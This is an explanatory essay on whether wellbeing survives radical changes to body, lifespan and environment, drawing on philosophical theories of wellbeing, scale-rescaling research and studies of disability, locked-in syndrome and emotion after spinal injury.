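# Whether human wellbeing survives radical changes to body, lifespan and environment

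## What it means for wellbeing to survive a change

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how illness, migration, sudden wealth and old age affect it. In the future, people might undergo much larger changes, such as living for centuries, replacing or leaving their bodies, or moving into surroundings built to suit them. Nobody has yet undergone these changes, so we have to judge them using evidence from milder ones and arguments about imaginary cases.

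Suppose Marta, a healthy woman of sixty, receives three offers. The first would give her 300 more years in good health. The second would transfer her mind to a computer, where it would run without her body. The third would give her a home in a world where engineers fit the climate, work, company and scenery to her. Marta wants to know whether she would still fare well if she accepted. Her wellbeing could fail to survive because its level falls, the standard for judging it changes, or she no longer exists.

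### Level, standard and person

A fall in level is the failure most people think of. Marta might be lonely in the designed world, or bored in her third century. But a level can belong to a moment or to a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* notes that some philosophers think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total. Suppose each year of Marta's life had a score and the scores could be added. Eighty years at 7 would total 560, while sixty years at 7 followed by 300 at 4 would total 1,620. In the longer life her level drops but her total nearly triples, and she spends most of her years at the lower level, which matters to anyone who cares about the shape of a life. Whether her wellbeing "survived" depends on whether Marta was asking about her level at a given time, her lifetime total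 or the shape of her life.

A person's standard for judging her wellbeing can change whether or not her wellbeing does. After a century in the designed world, Marta may call her life excellent because she now expects less of an excellent life, or mediocre because everyone around her lives so well. Either way, her rating can't be compared directly with the one she would have given at sixty. Health researchers call this problem response shift, and they have met it for decades in patients who rate their own condition before and after treatment. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, distinguish three forms of it. Patients may change what the points on the scale mean, give some parts of life more weight than before, or change what they mean by "quality of life". Someone who can no longer run might rate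 the same fatigue as milder, give friendship more weight, and stop counting sport as part of quality of life.

The same worry arises in philosophy about the standard that truly applies to Marta, not only the one she uses. Most philosophers assume that a single account of wellbeing covers every being whose life can go well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a minority propose one account for children and another for adults, or one for humans and another for other animals. If the minority are right, a large enough change might mean that a different account applies to Marta afterward, and it would be hard to make sense of the claim that she is "better off than before".

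A person's wellbeing can also be lost because the person is lost, since wellbeing always belongs to somebody. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a painting by Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. If the transfer to a computer produced a contented mind that was not Marta, none of that mind's wellbeing would be hers. Measuring how the mind felt could not reveal this, since every reading might be high. Whether the mind would be Marta is a question for theories of personal identity. It is separate from how good the mind's life is, so a miserable Marta aged 200 may have a better claim to be Marta than a cheerful copy does.

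### Three theories, one life

To say that wellbeing has fallen, one needs a view about what raises and lowers it. Philosophers usually sort such views into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This classification is adequate here, although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it standard but argues for a more expansive one.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for a person. According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

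A case that John Rawls made famous shows how widely the three theories can differ. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, wants more than anything to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she gets her wish, gives up mathematics and her friends to do it, and finds the counting mildly pleasant, a desire theorist should conclude that her life is going very well, since she has what she most wants. A hedonist will rate her life as only mildly good, because her days are only mildly pleasant. Someone whose objective list includes knowledge and friendship will think she has given up much of what makes a life good, however content she is. More facts about the mathematician would not settle the dispute, because all three theorists already agree on the facts.

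Each theory also has a known weakness, and Marta's offers expose all of them. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century hedonist, measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul choosing between eighty years of rich human life and an oyster's life, which contains only very faint pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life must be the better choice if it is long enough. Many people say it would never be better, however long it lasted. If they are right, 300 extra years of mild pleasure alone would not help Marta much. John Stuart Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so no amount of a low one need outweigh a high one. Critics have long objected that this brings in some value other than pleasure.

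The designed world poses a problem for desire theory. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, which the user then satisfies. Taking it would add thousands of fulfilled desires to a life, but hardly anyone thinks it would improve that life. Engineers who could shape Marta's desires could do something similar by giving her ones that are easy to satisfy. Desire theorists usually respond by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. Marta's wish not to become such a person would then count against the arrangement, but only as long as she kept that wish.

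Objective list theories avoid both problems but can be accused of elitism, because they imply that something can be good for Marta even if she neither enjoys nor wants it. Some philosophers therefore prefer a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire.

### What the surveys record

Almost all the evidence about real changes comes from asking people how they are. The usual questions fall into two groups that measure different things.

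Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their own life. The standard question appears in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which is guidance for national statistics offices: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". According to the guidance for interviewers, the answer should be a considered judgement rather than a report of current mood.

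Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. To measure it, the OECD asks people how happy, worried, calm or sad they felt yesterday, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("all of the time"). It asks about a single day because people remember their feelings less well over longer periods. It asks about good and bad feelings separately because, as the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) points out, someone can feel both strongly within the same 24 hours. A single day may not be typical of a person's life, so the OECD recommends its set of affect questions only for surveys of at least 2,000 people, where untypical days average out. To learn how Marta herself feels, one would have to ask her on many days.

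The two measures can give different results and both be correct. A nurse at the end of a hard week may have felt tired and worried all of yesterday and still rate her life at 8.

Neither measure is neutral between the theories. Affect is close to what a hedonist cares about. Life satisfaction looks more like a desire theorist's measure, since it measures how far a person's life matches what they want from it. *Life satisfaction theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, goes further and argues that the view that wellbeing is life satisfaction is itself a desire theory, one concerned with desires about life as a whole. An objective list theorist also needs data on health, knowledge, safety and social ties, which the OECD's wider framework covers separately.

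### Adaptation and rescaling

Suppose now that Marta moves into the designed world. She rated her life 7 out of 10 before the move, and five years later she rates it 7 again. It would be natural to conclude that the move made no lasting difference. That conclusion may be wrong, and a short formula shows why:

R = f(U)

U is Marta's actual satisfaction with her life, which nobody else can observe. R is the number she reports, and f is whatever she does to turn U into R. Fabian (2021), in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis*, compares this step to marking schoolwork. Two teachers can agree about how good an essay is and still give it different grades, because one marks more strictly. A person can also become a stricter marker over time.

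Hedonic adaptation is a change in U in which a person's actual feelings or satisfaction return towards their earlier level after a change. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes a model by Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein in which people respond to the gap between their present circumstances, X, and a comparison level, A, that drifts towards whatever they have recently experienced. Suppose Marta's circumstances jump from 5 to 9 while her comparison level starts at 5 and closes half of the remaining distance each year. Her pleasure comes from the gap, which is 4 at first, then 2, then 1, then 0.5. The model also allows for a second process, in which her comparison level stays the same but she becomes less sensitive to differences. It also includes a constant for things that are good or bad in themselves, whose effect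 never wears off.

An unchanged 7 matters because people do not always adapt completely. Psychologists long believed that people return to a fixed personal level of happiness after almost anything, but large surveys that followed the same people for years have undermined that belief. *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* lists divorce, the death of a spouse, unemployment and disability among the events associated with lasting changes in wellbeing. Luhmann and Intelisano report that about a fifth of people show significant and lasting rises or falls in life satisfaction over many years.

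Rescaling is a change in f. The person comes to mean something different by the points of the scale, so the same number stands for a different level of satisfaction. There is reason to expect this after a radical change, because a scale from 0 to 10 has no units and people seem to spread it evenly over the possibilities they know about. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) describes an experiment in which the economist Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people to attach ages to five labels running from "young" to "old". The subjects divided the life expectancy of the day into five equal spans of 15 years. If everyone lived to 360, the same habit would make "young" last until 72. Similarly, in research that Fabian cites, an 80-year-old and a 40-year-old meant different things by "perfect health" when they rated themselves against it.

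Prati and Senik write the reporting step as R = (U − k) / d, where R is the reported score, U is the person's actual satisfaction, k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved, and d is how much the scale has stretched. Before the move, k is 0 and d is 1, so Marta's report of 7 stands for 7 units of satisfaction. Suppose that living in the designed world shows her how good a life can be, and the top of her scale moves from 10 units to 12 while the bottom stays at 0. Then d is 1.2, and her second 7 stands for 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 units. She is 1.4 units more satisfied than before, even though she reports the same score.

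| Marta's situation | Bottom of scale | Top of scale | Actual satisfaction (U) | Reported number (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| After, fully adapted | 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| After, scale stretched upwards | 0 | 12 | 8.4 | 7 |
| After, whole scale moved up | 2 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| After, scale shrunk | 0 | 8 | 5.6 | 7 |

The last row matters as much as the others, because if the designed world narrows Marta's idea of what life can offer, she has lost something even though her score stays at 7.

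The arithmetic treats every step of the scale as the same size. *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement* reports interviews with 100 UK residents, who rarely described their answers that way, and many of whom never used the top of the scale. But in new experiments, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) find in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* that answers depart only mildly from equal steps, so equal steps are a fair simplification for an example like this one. The interviews also show that major shocks appear to change what the points mean, which is more troubling for Marta's case.

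### Why the ratings cannot settle it

We can't tell which row of the table is correct from the two 7s alone. Each rating depends on two unknowns, U and f, and a change in one can offset a change in the other. Marta's satisfaction may have risen to 8.4 in her first month and then fallen back to 7, or it may have stayed at 8.4 while she came to rate it more strictly. Prati and Senik call the two explanations observationally equivalent and think both processes probably happen at once. More ratings of the same kind would not help, even if she gave one every year for 300 years.

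Other kinds of evidence help somewhat. The most popular method is to ask people to rate their past again after the change. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, education researchers proposed this in 1979 after a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the course as beneficial. Perhaps it had taught them to notice dogmatism. If Marta's scale has stretched by a factor of 1.2, she should now rate her old life at 7 / 1.2, or about 5.8. If she has adapted and remembers her old feelings correctly, she should still rate it at 7.

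This interpretation depends on Marta remembering her old feelings correctly. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people asked about their past satisfaction judge their old circumstances by their present aspirations, without recalling the satisfaction itself at all. If he is right, a fully adapted Marta might also answer 5.8, because she thinks she could not bear her old flat now. The method Prati and Senik use to study national wealth and happiness assumes that people remember their past satisfaction at least in part.

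Some findings are hard to explain by bad memory alone. Fabian discusses Tongans who won places in New Zealand through a visa lottery and whose real incomes rose. On a ladder from poorest to rich, they placed themselves no higher than applicants who had stayed in Tonga placed themselves, yet they put their former position in Tonga three-quarters of a rung below their present one. Income can be checked, so we know that their circumstances improved in a way their present rating did not reflect. Fabian also ran two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, designed to make memory errors an unlikely explanation. Many respondents thought their lives were getting better but gave the same rating from year to year.

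The usual size of the effect is less certain. Of the 150 health studies that Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed, 130 found some response shift, but it appeared in only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects the studies tested. Where the meaning of the scale had changed, the typical shift was modest, at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Illness or treatment had changed part of these patients' lives, but Marta's offers would change nearly all of hers, so her shift would probably be at least this large.

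Behaviour offers a check that does not rely on memory. Harrison argues in a forum post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, that if people had become happier but rated their happiness more strictly, low ratings should have become a weaker predictor of leaving a job or a partner, and they have not. Commenters objected that leaving may have become easier, and that some kinds of stretching in the rating scale would strengthen the link between low ratings and leaving. Harrison accepts that the evidence is weak, and that it counts more against a shift of the whole scale than against stretching. The equivalent test for Marta would be to let her leave the designed world and see whether she does.

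Even these checks fail for the transfer to a computer. The OECD's guidance rules out proxy answers, in which one person reports on another's satisfaction. The mind in the computer rates Marta's old life at 5.8, but whether this is a proxy answer depends on whether that mind is Marta.

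## Paralysis and locked-in syndrome

Marta's second offer would take away her body. Nobody has lived that way, but some people have lost almost all control over their bodies through spinal injury, stroke or disease. The extreme case is locked-in syndrome, in which a person is awake and thinks clearly but cannot speak or move their arms and legs. Most people with it communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem.

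Studies of wellbeing after disability seem to conflict. Surveys that followed thousands of people for years found that those who became disabled were less satisfied with their lives afterwards. Yet when researchers asked people with locked-in syndrome how they were, most said they were happy.

### People followed from before a disability

Measuring recovery requires a wellbeing rating from before the injury, but nobody knows in advance who will be injured. The 1978 comparison of accident victims and lottery winners lacked such ratings, as did many later studies. Household panels solve this problem by asking a large sample of people the same questions every year. When some of them become disabled, their earlier answers are already on file.

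In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas used two of these panels to follow 679 Germans for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 Britons for about three and a half years before and five years after. Their happiness fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations. In the British survey, one standard deviation among people without a disability is 1.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7, so the drops would be about half a point to 1.6 points. People regained little of the lost happiness over the following years. Gilbert, in *Adaptation to disability*, adds that people with more severe disabilities ended up less happy, and that changes in income and employment did not explain the result.

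In *Does Happiness Adapt?*, the economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) reached a different conclusion from the same surveys. They counted people as disabled only if sickness or disability kept them from working. They classed the disability as severe if the person also could not do at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs, dressing or walking for ten minutes, and as moderate otherwise. Among the 61 people with five consecutive years of answers, average life satisfaction was about 4.8 before the disability, 3.7 in its first year and 4.1 two years later.

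Their main estimates come from an equation with three terms for disability:

S = a + b₁D + b₂P + b₃(D × P) + other factors

S is life satisfaction, D is 1 if the person is disabled this year and 0 if not, and P is the share of the previous three years spent disabled. Life satisfaction therefore changes by b₁ for a newly disabled person and by b₁ + b₂ + b₃ for someone who has been disabled throughout. For moderate disability, the estimates were −0.407, −0.055 and 0.266, which add up to about −0.2. "50% adaptation" means that half of the initial loss had gone after three years, not that people returned to half of their earlier satisfaction.

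| Disability and method | Loss at onset | Loss after three years | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | 0.41 | 0.20 | about half |
| Severe, fixed effects | 0.60 | 0.41 | about a third |
| Moderate, random effects | 0.63 | 0.77 | none |
| Severe, random effects | 0.96 | 1.06 | none |

A fixed-effects model compares each person only with themselves in other years. A random-effects model also compares different people with each other. People three years into a disability are a different group from people in their first year. If they were less satisfied to begin with, comparing them with others makes the lasting loss look larger and can hide individual people's recovery. The British data show some sign of this, because the 61 people averaged 4.8 even before they became disabled, against 5.28 for people without a disability. Lucas used a multilevel method that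 Oswald and Powdthavee consider closer to random effects. They think this probably explains the disagreement, but say they could not fully resolve it.

Marta wants to know what would happen to her, so comparing each person with themselves seems the better guide. The size of the recovery is still uncertain. When Oswald and Powdthavee kept only people who had answered every year, their estimate of recovery after severe disability rose from about 30% to more than 60%, and they could not rule out a full recovery after moderate disability.

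How long the disability lasts may matter more than the choice of model. In *The dynamic effect of disability on work and subjective well-being*, Jones, Mavromaras and colleagues (2018) followed about 12,600 working-age Australians between 2001 and 2013, and also allowed for fixed differences between people. Those who reported a disability in only one period soon regained their earlier satisfaction, but those with a severe disability that lasted at least three years showed little recovery even after ten years. Losing a body would be a severe and lasting disability, so this is the least encouraging panel result for Marta.

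Some of the recovery that Oswald and Powdthavee found could also be rescaling. They reply that people with long-standing disabilities still give lower ratings, which would be odd if those people had changed what they meant by the scale. But this rules out only complete rescaling, since partial rescaling would produce the same partial recovery. Their better evidence is that scores on a separate questionnaire about psychiatric distress also recovered.

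### What locked-in people report

Locked-in syndrome is too rare to study well through household panels, so researchers have gone through patient associations. In the best-known survey, *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of the French association for the syndrome in January 2008. They received 91 replies and excluded 26 that lacked answers about quality of life. The remaining 65 respondents had been locked in for a median of eight years.

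Each person rated their present life against their own memories, with +5 as the best period before the syndrome and −5 as the worst period they had ever had. Forty-seven people (72%) gave a score of 0 or higher, and the researchers classed them as happy. Their median score was +3, and the median for the other 18 was −4.

Anchoring the scale in a person's own past should stop them from rating themselves against other patients, but the bottom anchor can move. For some people, the worst period may have been the first months of the syndrome itself. Suppose a man's satisfaction was 9 at his best and 3 at his worst before the stroke, and is 5 now. He is a third of the way up from his worst time to his best, which is a score of −1.7. If his satisfaction fell to 0 in intensive care, the same 5 is more than halfway up and scores +0.6. He would then be classed as happy instead of unhappy only because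 the illness gave him a worse time to remember. Bruno and colleagues also point out that paralysed people sometimes remember their past as happier than other people do, which could make their scores too low.

The 72% figure has several other limitations. It counts patients who scored 0 as happy, although 0 means a life midway between a person's best and worst times. Patients answered with the aid of a helper, often someone they depended on, and may not have wanted to tell that person they were miserable. About 55% had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs, so many were no longer as completely locked in as the name suggests. Those who skipped the questions about quality of life were in more pain than those who answered.

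Non-response is the largest gap in the data. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, only 47 (28%) of the 168 people invited were happy. If everyone missing was happy, the figure would be 89%. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made their patients look happier than they were.

Of the whole group, 58% did not want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. Only about half of the happy patients wanted resuscitation, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Perhaps some of the happy patients were less happy than they said. Others may have enjoyed their lives but not wanted emergency treatment to prolong them, particularly after learning how disabled a person can be and still survive. The survey did not include healthy people of the same age, so it is hard to know how unusual these refusals are. Four of the 59 people who answered a question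 about euthanasia wished for it.

*Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) used the same scale and recruited through the same association, but surveyed people twice, in 2007 and 2013. The team sent out 197 questionnaires in 2007 and got 67 back, and 39 of those 67 people replied again in 2013. Among the 30 who gave a score both times, eleven scores had gone up, nine had gone down and ten had not changed. Eleven of the 39 had become physically worse, for instance by developing chronic pain or needing a tube to breathe. Their scores were not significantly lower than the others', but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real difference. Of the 23 who had wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still did in 2013. This team and Bruno's recruited through the same association within months of each other, so their samples may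 overlap and the two results should not count as fully independent.

A Polish team studied people whose condition was more severe. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, and patients who survive long enough on a ventilator can become locked in. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019) visited 19 locked-in patients at home. Most answered by blinking or by looking at letters on a screen that tracked their gaze, and the interviews took three to four hours. On the scale from worst to best period, their median was +1, and 8 of the 19 scored below zero. They did much better on a second measure, with 17 of the 19 scoring above the halfway mark. For that measure, each patient named the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated their satisfaction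 with each.

The gap between the two results makes sense, because a patient who no longer cares about sport doesn't score lower on the second measure for being unable to play it, but may still remember the years of playing it as the best of their life.

Seventeen of the 19 patients said they would choose invasive ventilation and a feeding tube again, although doctors had started ventilation in an emergency for most of them. Only two had a clinically significant wish to die sooner. Family carers judged the patients to be more depressed than the patients themselves reported. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (2023) that earlier studies found the same tendency among carers and relatives.

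### Separating adaptation from rescaling

In *Changes in life satisfaction in persons with spinal cord injury* (2012), van Leeuwen, Post and colleagues asked patients in Dutch rehabilitation centres three questions to distinguish adaptation to the injury from rescaling, a change in how people use the rating scale. Patients rated their current life from 1 to 6 and compared it with life before the injury, from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"). At the start of rehabilitation and again five years after leaving, they also rated their life before the injury from 1 to 6.

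As in Marta's case, a changed rating of the old life suggests a changed scale or a faulty memory. If the first two ratings rise together and the rating of the past does not change, the patient has probably adapted. If the patient rates life now higher but the comparison with the past does not improve, van Leeuwen and colleagues suspect rescaling. They applied this test to 96 people in three groups. The median answers at the beginning and end were as follows.

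| Group | Life now | Compared with before | Life before the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low satisfaction (38 people) | 2 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 6 → 6 |
| Recovery (34 people) | 2 → 5 | 1 → 3.5 | 6 → 5 |
| High satisfaction (24 people) | 5 → 5 | 4 → 5.5 | 6 → 5 |

They concluded that the low group had rescaled and the recovery group had adapted. The high group's score in the first column stayed at 5, but its members came to rate their old lives lower, and half of them ended up calling their present lives "better" or "much better" than before. Marta might also have changed, even though her score stayed at 7.

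The conclusion about the recovery group is weaker than it sounds. The group's ratings of their past lives also dropped, and the share who called those lives "very satisfying" fell from 62% to 32%. The researchers treated this drop as no change because it fell well short of their strict threshold for statistical significance. They had also used the first two ratings to sort people into groups, so those ratings were certain to rise in a group defined by recovery. They left out another 49 people who had answered at both the start and end of the study, including the few whose satisfaction fell steeply.

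In a second Dutch study, *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* (2013), Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout asked 44 people with spinal injuries to mark their health on a line from death to perfect health. They also asked how many years of life they would give up to have perfect health for the rest. Someone with 20 years left who would give up 5 values their present health at 15/20, or 0.75. Answers to the second question should be less affected by changes in how patients use the scale, because a year stays the same length whatever happens to them.

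Patients marked their health on the line at 0.67 shortly before leaving rehabilitation and at 0.65 once they were settled at home. At home, however, they recalled their earlier health as 0.59, so they thought they had improved even though their marks showed no improvement. When they valued their health by trading years of life, the value rose from 0.62 to 0.69, and they recalled the earlier value almost exactly, as 0.61. Poor memory is an unlikely explanation, because the same people remembered well on one measure and badly on the other. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout conclude that patients had changed what positions on the line meant to them. Individual answers about years varied widely, so the accurate recall holds only for the group average.

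Rescaling seems to have hidden patients' progress here. From the first interview to the last, their valuations rose by 0.25 in the time trade-off, but by a statistically insignificant 0.06 when they marked a rating on a line. People who distrust disabled patients' ratings usually suspect the opposite, that rescaling makes patients look happier than they are.

*Longitudinal measurement invariance of the international spinal cord injury quality of life* (2021) used data from 218 Swiss patients to test whether people with the same underlying wellbeing gave the same answers to a three-item questionnaire at different stages of rehabilitation. They did for satisfaction with life as a whole and with psychological health, which gives some reassurance that these ratings can be compared over time. They rated their physical health more harshly in the early weeks. The test detects a change in one answer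 relative to the others, so it would miss a shift that affected all three equally.

Researchers also disagree about whether rescaling is an error. The physician Peter Ubel and colleagues treat it as a measurement error, distinct from real changes in quality of life. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think that lowering one's standards can be a healthy part of coming to terms with an injury. The two groups may be describing different things, because a person who stops comparing each day with life before the accident may really feel better, which would be adaptation rather than rescaling.

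### The disability paradox

Researchers use the term "disability paradox" when people with severe and lasting disabilities report a good quality of life. These reports are paradoxical only if one assumes that such a life must go badly. Bruno and colleagues note that some writers reject this assumption and argue that we should take disabled people's answers at face value, which leaves no paradox. On this view, the reports are surprising because healthy people are poor at predicting how good life with a disability would be.

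The locked-in surveys partly support this reply. In the Polish study, the five patients who could make no measurable movement all reported a positive quality of life. But that study compared only a handful of people, all of them severely disabled. In the far larger British panel, more severe disability clearly went with lower satisfaction, which averaged 5.28 for people without a disability, 4.69 for the moderately disabled and 4.05 for the severely disabled.

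These findings conflict less than the word "paradox" suggests. The midpoint of the British scale is 4, so even severely disabled people were, on average, about as satisfied as dissatisfied. They had lost a good deal without becoming miserable. Individuals in the Dutch study's low-satisfaction group showed the same pattern. Five years after leaving rehabilitation, 55% of them rated their lives as at least "somewhat satisfying", and every one of them said life was worse than before the injury. These self-reports support the claim that life with a severe disability can be good, but not the claim that the disability did them no harm, because many of them say that it did.

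How strongly the good ratings support a claim of wellbeing also depends on one's theory of wellbeing. They count most for someone who equates wellbeing with satisfaction. For an objective list theorist, it also matters that 82% of the French respondents were comfortable with their personal relationships, but only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. A desire theorist has to ask whether the patients want less because less is now possible for them, which is the problem of adaptive preferences.

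### Who recovers, and who is left to answer

Bruno and colleagues analysed the possible influences together and found that happiness was associated with more years in the syndrome, freedom from anxiety, and some recovery of speech. Unhappy patients were also more often dissatisfied with their mobility and leisure. Age, income, religion and having a partner made no clear difference. All the factors together explained 38% of the variation in happiness scores, leaving most of it unexplained.

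Personality may account for some of the rest. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, a panel study of 307 people who became disabled, found that after four years the moderately agreeable were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than the moderately disagreeable. The researchers had measured personality before the disability began, so the disability cannot have caused the differences in personality.

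In the French follow-up, people who relied on a yes-no code to communicate had a median score of +2 in 2013, against +3 for those who did not, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for suicidal thoughts. A 2026 review, *Innovation, Adaptation, and Human Dignity in Assistive Robotics in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, reports that quality of life in ALS is lower in patients whose speech is impaired, but does not depend on physical function in general.

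*Assessing consciousness in patients with locked-in syndrome using their EEG* (2025) cites the French follow-up to argue that communication aids sustain quality of life, but the follow-up did not test the aids. In 2013, people with electronic communication devices had a lower median score than people without them (1.5 against 3), though chance could explain the gap. People who can still speak have less need of a device, so a simple comparison of users with non-users reveals little about what the devices do.

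Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into movements of a cursor, a robotic arm or a person's own muscles, raise the same hope. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* (2026) credits them with improving quality of life after spinal injury by restoring actions such as reaching and self-feeding. *Relational personhood* (2026) argues that the usual questionnaires may not capture what an implant does for its user. Many of them ask about physical functioning, so a father who can talk to his daughter again might gain a great deal but score about the same as before.

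Other people's behaviour also affects wellbeing. *Locked in or locked out?*, a post on the Leiden Psychology Blog, describes a psychologist's interviews with more than 30 people with paralysis of all four limbs or locked-in syndrome, most of whom rated their lives 7 or 8 out of 10. Their distress came from exclusion. One man, locked in for over 20 years, said it hurt when people in a bar turned their backs because they did not know what to say to him. Another ran a company with his wife and went out with his motorcycle club in a sidecar.

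A less hopeful possible explanation for the link between happiness and years in the syndrome is that unhappy patients die sooner. Suppose 100 people become locked in, 50 of them contented and 50 miserable, and nobody's feelings change. If 10 of the contented and 30 of the miserable die over the next decade, a survey will find 40 contented people among 60 survivors. The contented share will have risen from 50% to 67% without anyone becoming happier. Bruno and colleagues suggest that unhappy patients may be more prone to complications, doctors may treat them less vigorously, and more of them may refuse treatment.

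According to Rousseau and colleagues, 87% of people whose locked-in syndrome has a vascular cause, such as a stroke, die within four months, while 83% of those who become stable live for at least ten years. Surveys of long-term patients therefore cover a small fraction of the people who become locked in. Only two people are known to have died during the six-year follow-up, but 28 of the original 67 did not return the second questionnaire. Following the same people over time removes part of this selection problem, provided that those who leave a study are no unhappier than those who stay. In the British panel, Oswald and Powdthavee found that neither a new disability nor low satisfaction made people significantly more likely to drop out the following year.

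## Losing or gaining senses, limbs and bodily feeling

Paralysis takes away control of the body. Marta's transfer to a computer would also take away bodily feelings such as a racing heart, a tight stomach or warm skin. The psychologist William James argued in 1884 that emotions consist of such feelings. If he was right, a mind cut off from its body would have no joy or fear, and according to hedonism its life would contain much less that was good or bad.

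### Emotion after spinal injury

James thought that when someone meets a bear, their heart pounds first, and their fear is the perception of that and other changes in the body. Most people assume instead that the fear makes the heart pound. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, divides James's theory into three steps: an event changes the body, the person senses the change, and the sensing produces the emotional feeling. Rolls objects that this doesn't explain why a bear changes the body when other things do not. Marta's question about the later steps is whether the feeling survives if the person can no longer sense the change.

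Spinal injuries offer a partial test of James's theory, because the spinal cord carries most of the signals between the brain and the body below the neck. An injury high in the neck cuts off more of the body than one near the base of the spine, so if James was right, it should dull emotion more.

George Hohmann, a paraplegic psychologist, looked for this pattern in 25 male veterans in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966). He chose about five men with injuries at each of five levels of the spine. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after it, and to say how the feelings differed.

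| Feeling | Weaker since injury | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |

Higher injuries more often reduced fear, as James would have predicted. All five men with neck injuries felt less fear than before, and none of the five with the lowest injuries did. One man with a neck injury said he now got "thinking mad, not shaking mad". When another man's fishing boat was sinking in a storm, he knew he was afraid but did not feel the trapped panic he would once have felt.

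Sentimentality fits James's theory less well, since nearly all the men choked up more easily at films or farewells after their injuries. James could reply that tears and a lump in the throat arise above the injury, where the men could still feel them. Hohmann suspected that the men were mildly depressed, or had become more sensitive to their own feelings after adjusting to the injury.

Later researchers largely failed to find the dulling. In 1988, Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher found little sign of it when they compared people with and without spinal injuries. Their comparison depended less on memories of life before the injury, but the groups may have differed in other ways. Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, kept Hohmann's before-and-after design and tried to fix its flaws. They told 37 Dutch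 patients that the experiences from before and after the injury had to match in both the trigger and how much was personally at stake. Patients then went through a list of statements about each experience, some describing the body ("My hands were shaky") and others describing thoughts and urges ("Everything seemed out of proportion").

Twenty-three patients could recall matching experiences of fear from before and after the injury. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. Neither score changed significantly for anger. All 37 patients also rated how five emotions had changed in strength, speed, duration and frequency. On 18 of these 20 scales, patients on average reported more emotion.

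Bermond and colleagues offer two explanations for Hohmann's different result. Hohmann asked for a *notable* experience from before the injury but only a *comparable* one from after it. A man might pick the most frightening hour of his youth, a 9 out of 10, and then an ordinary recent scare of the same kind, a 6. His fear would seem to have fallen even if his capacity for it hadn't changed. Hohmann also expected dulled emotion and did the interviews himself, so he may have steered the answers. When Bermond's team told their own patients afterwards that most theories give the body a role in emotion, about 20% changed their minds about how emotional they were.

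That last finding weakens both studies, since it shows how easily patients revise such reports. Hohmann distrusted able-bodied interviewers because some of his men had told an earlier one that little had changed, and later admitted that they had given him false information. The Dutch study also has a more basic limitation as a test of James's theory. On average, its patients reported as much bodily feeling in fear as before their injuries, perhaps because they had phantom sensations or stronger sensations in the parts they could still feel. The relevant comparison is therefore between patients with higher and lower injuries. Those with higher injuries felt fear less strongly in their bodies, but the mental side of their fear was not noticeably weaker.

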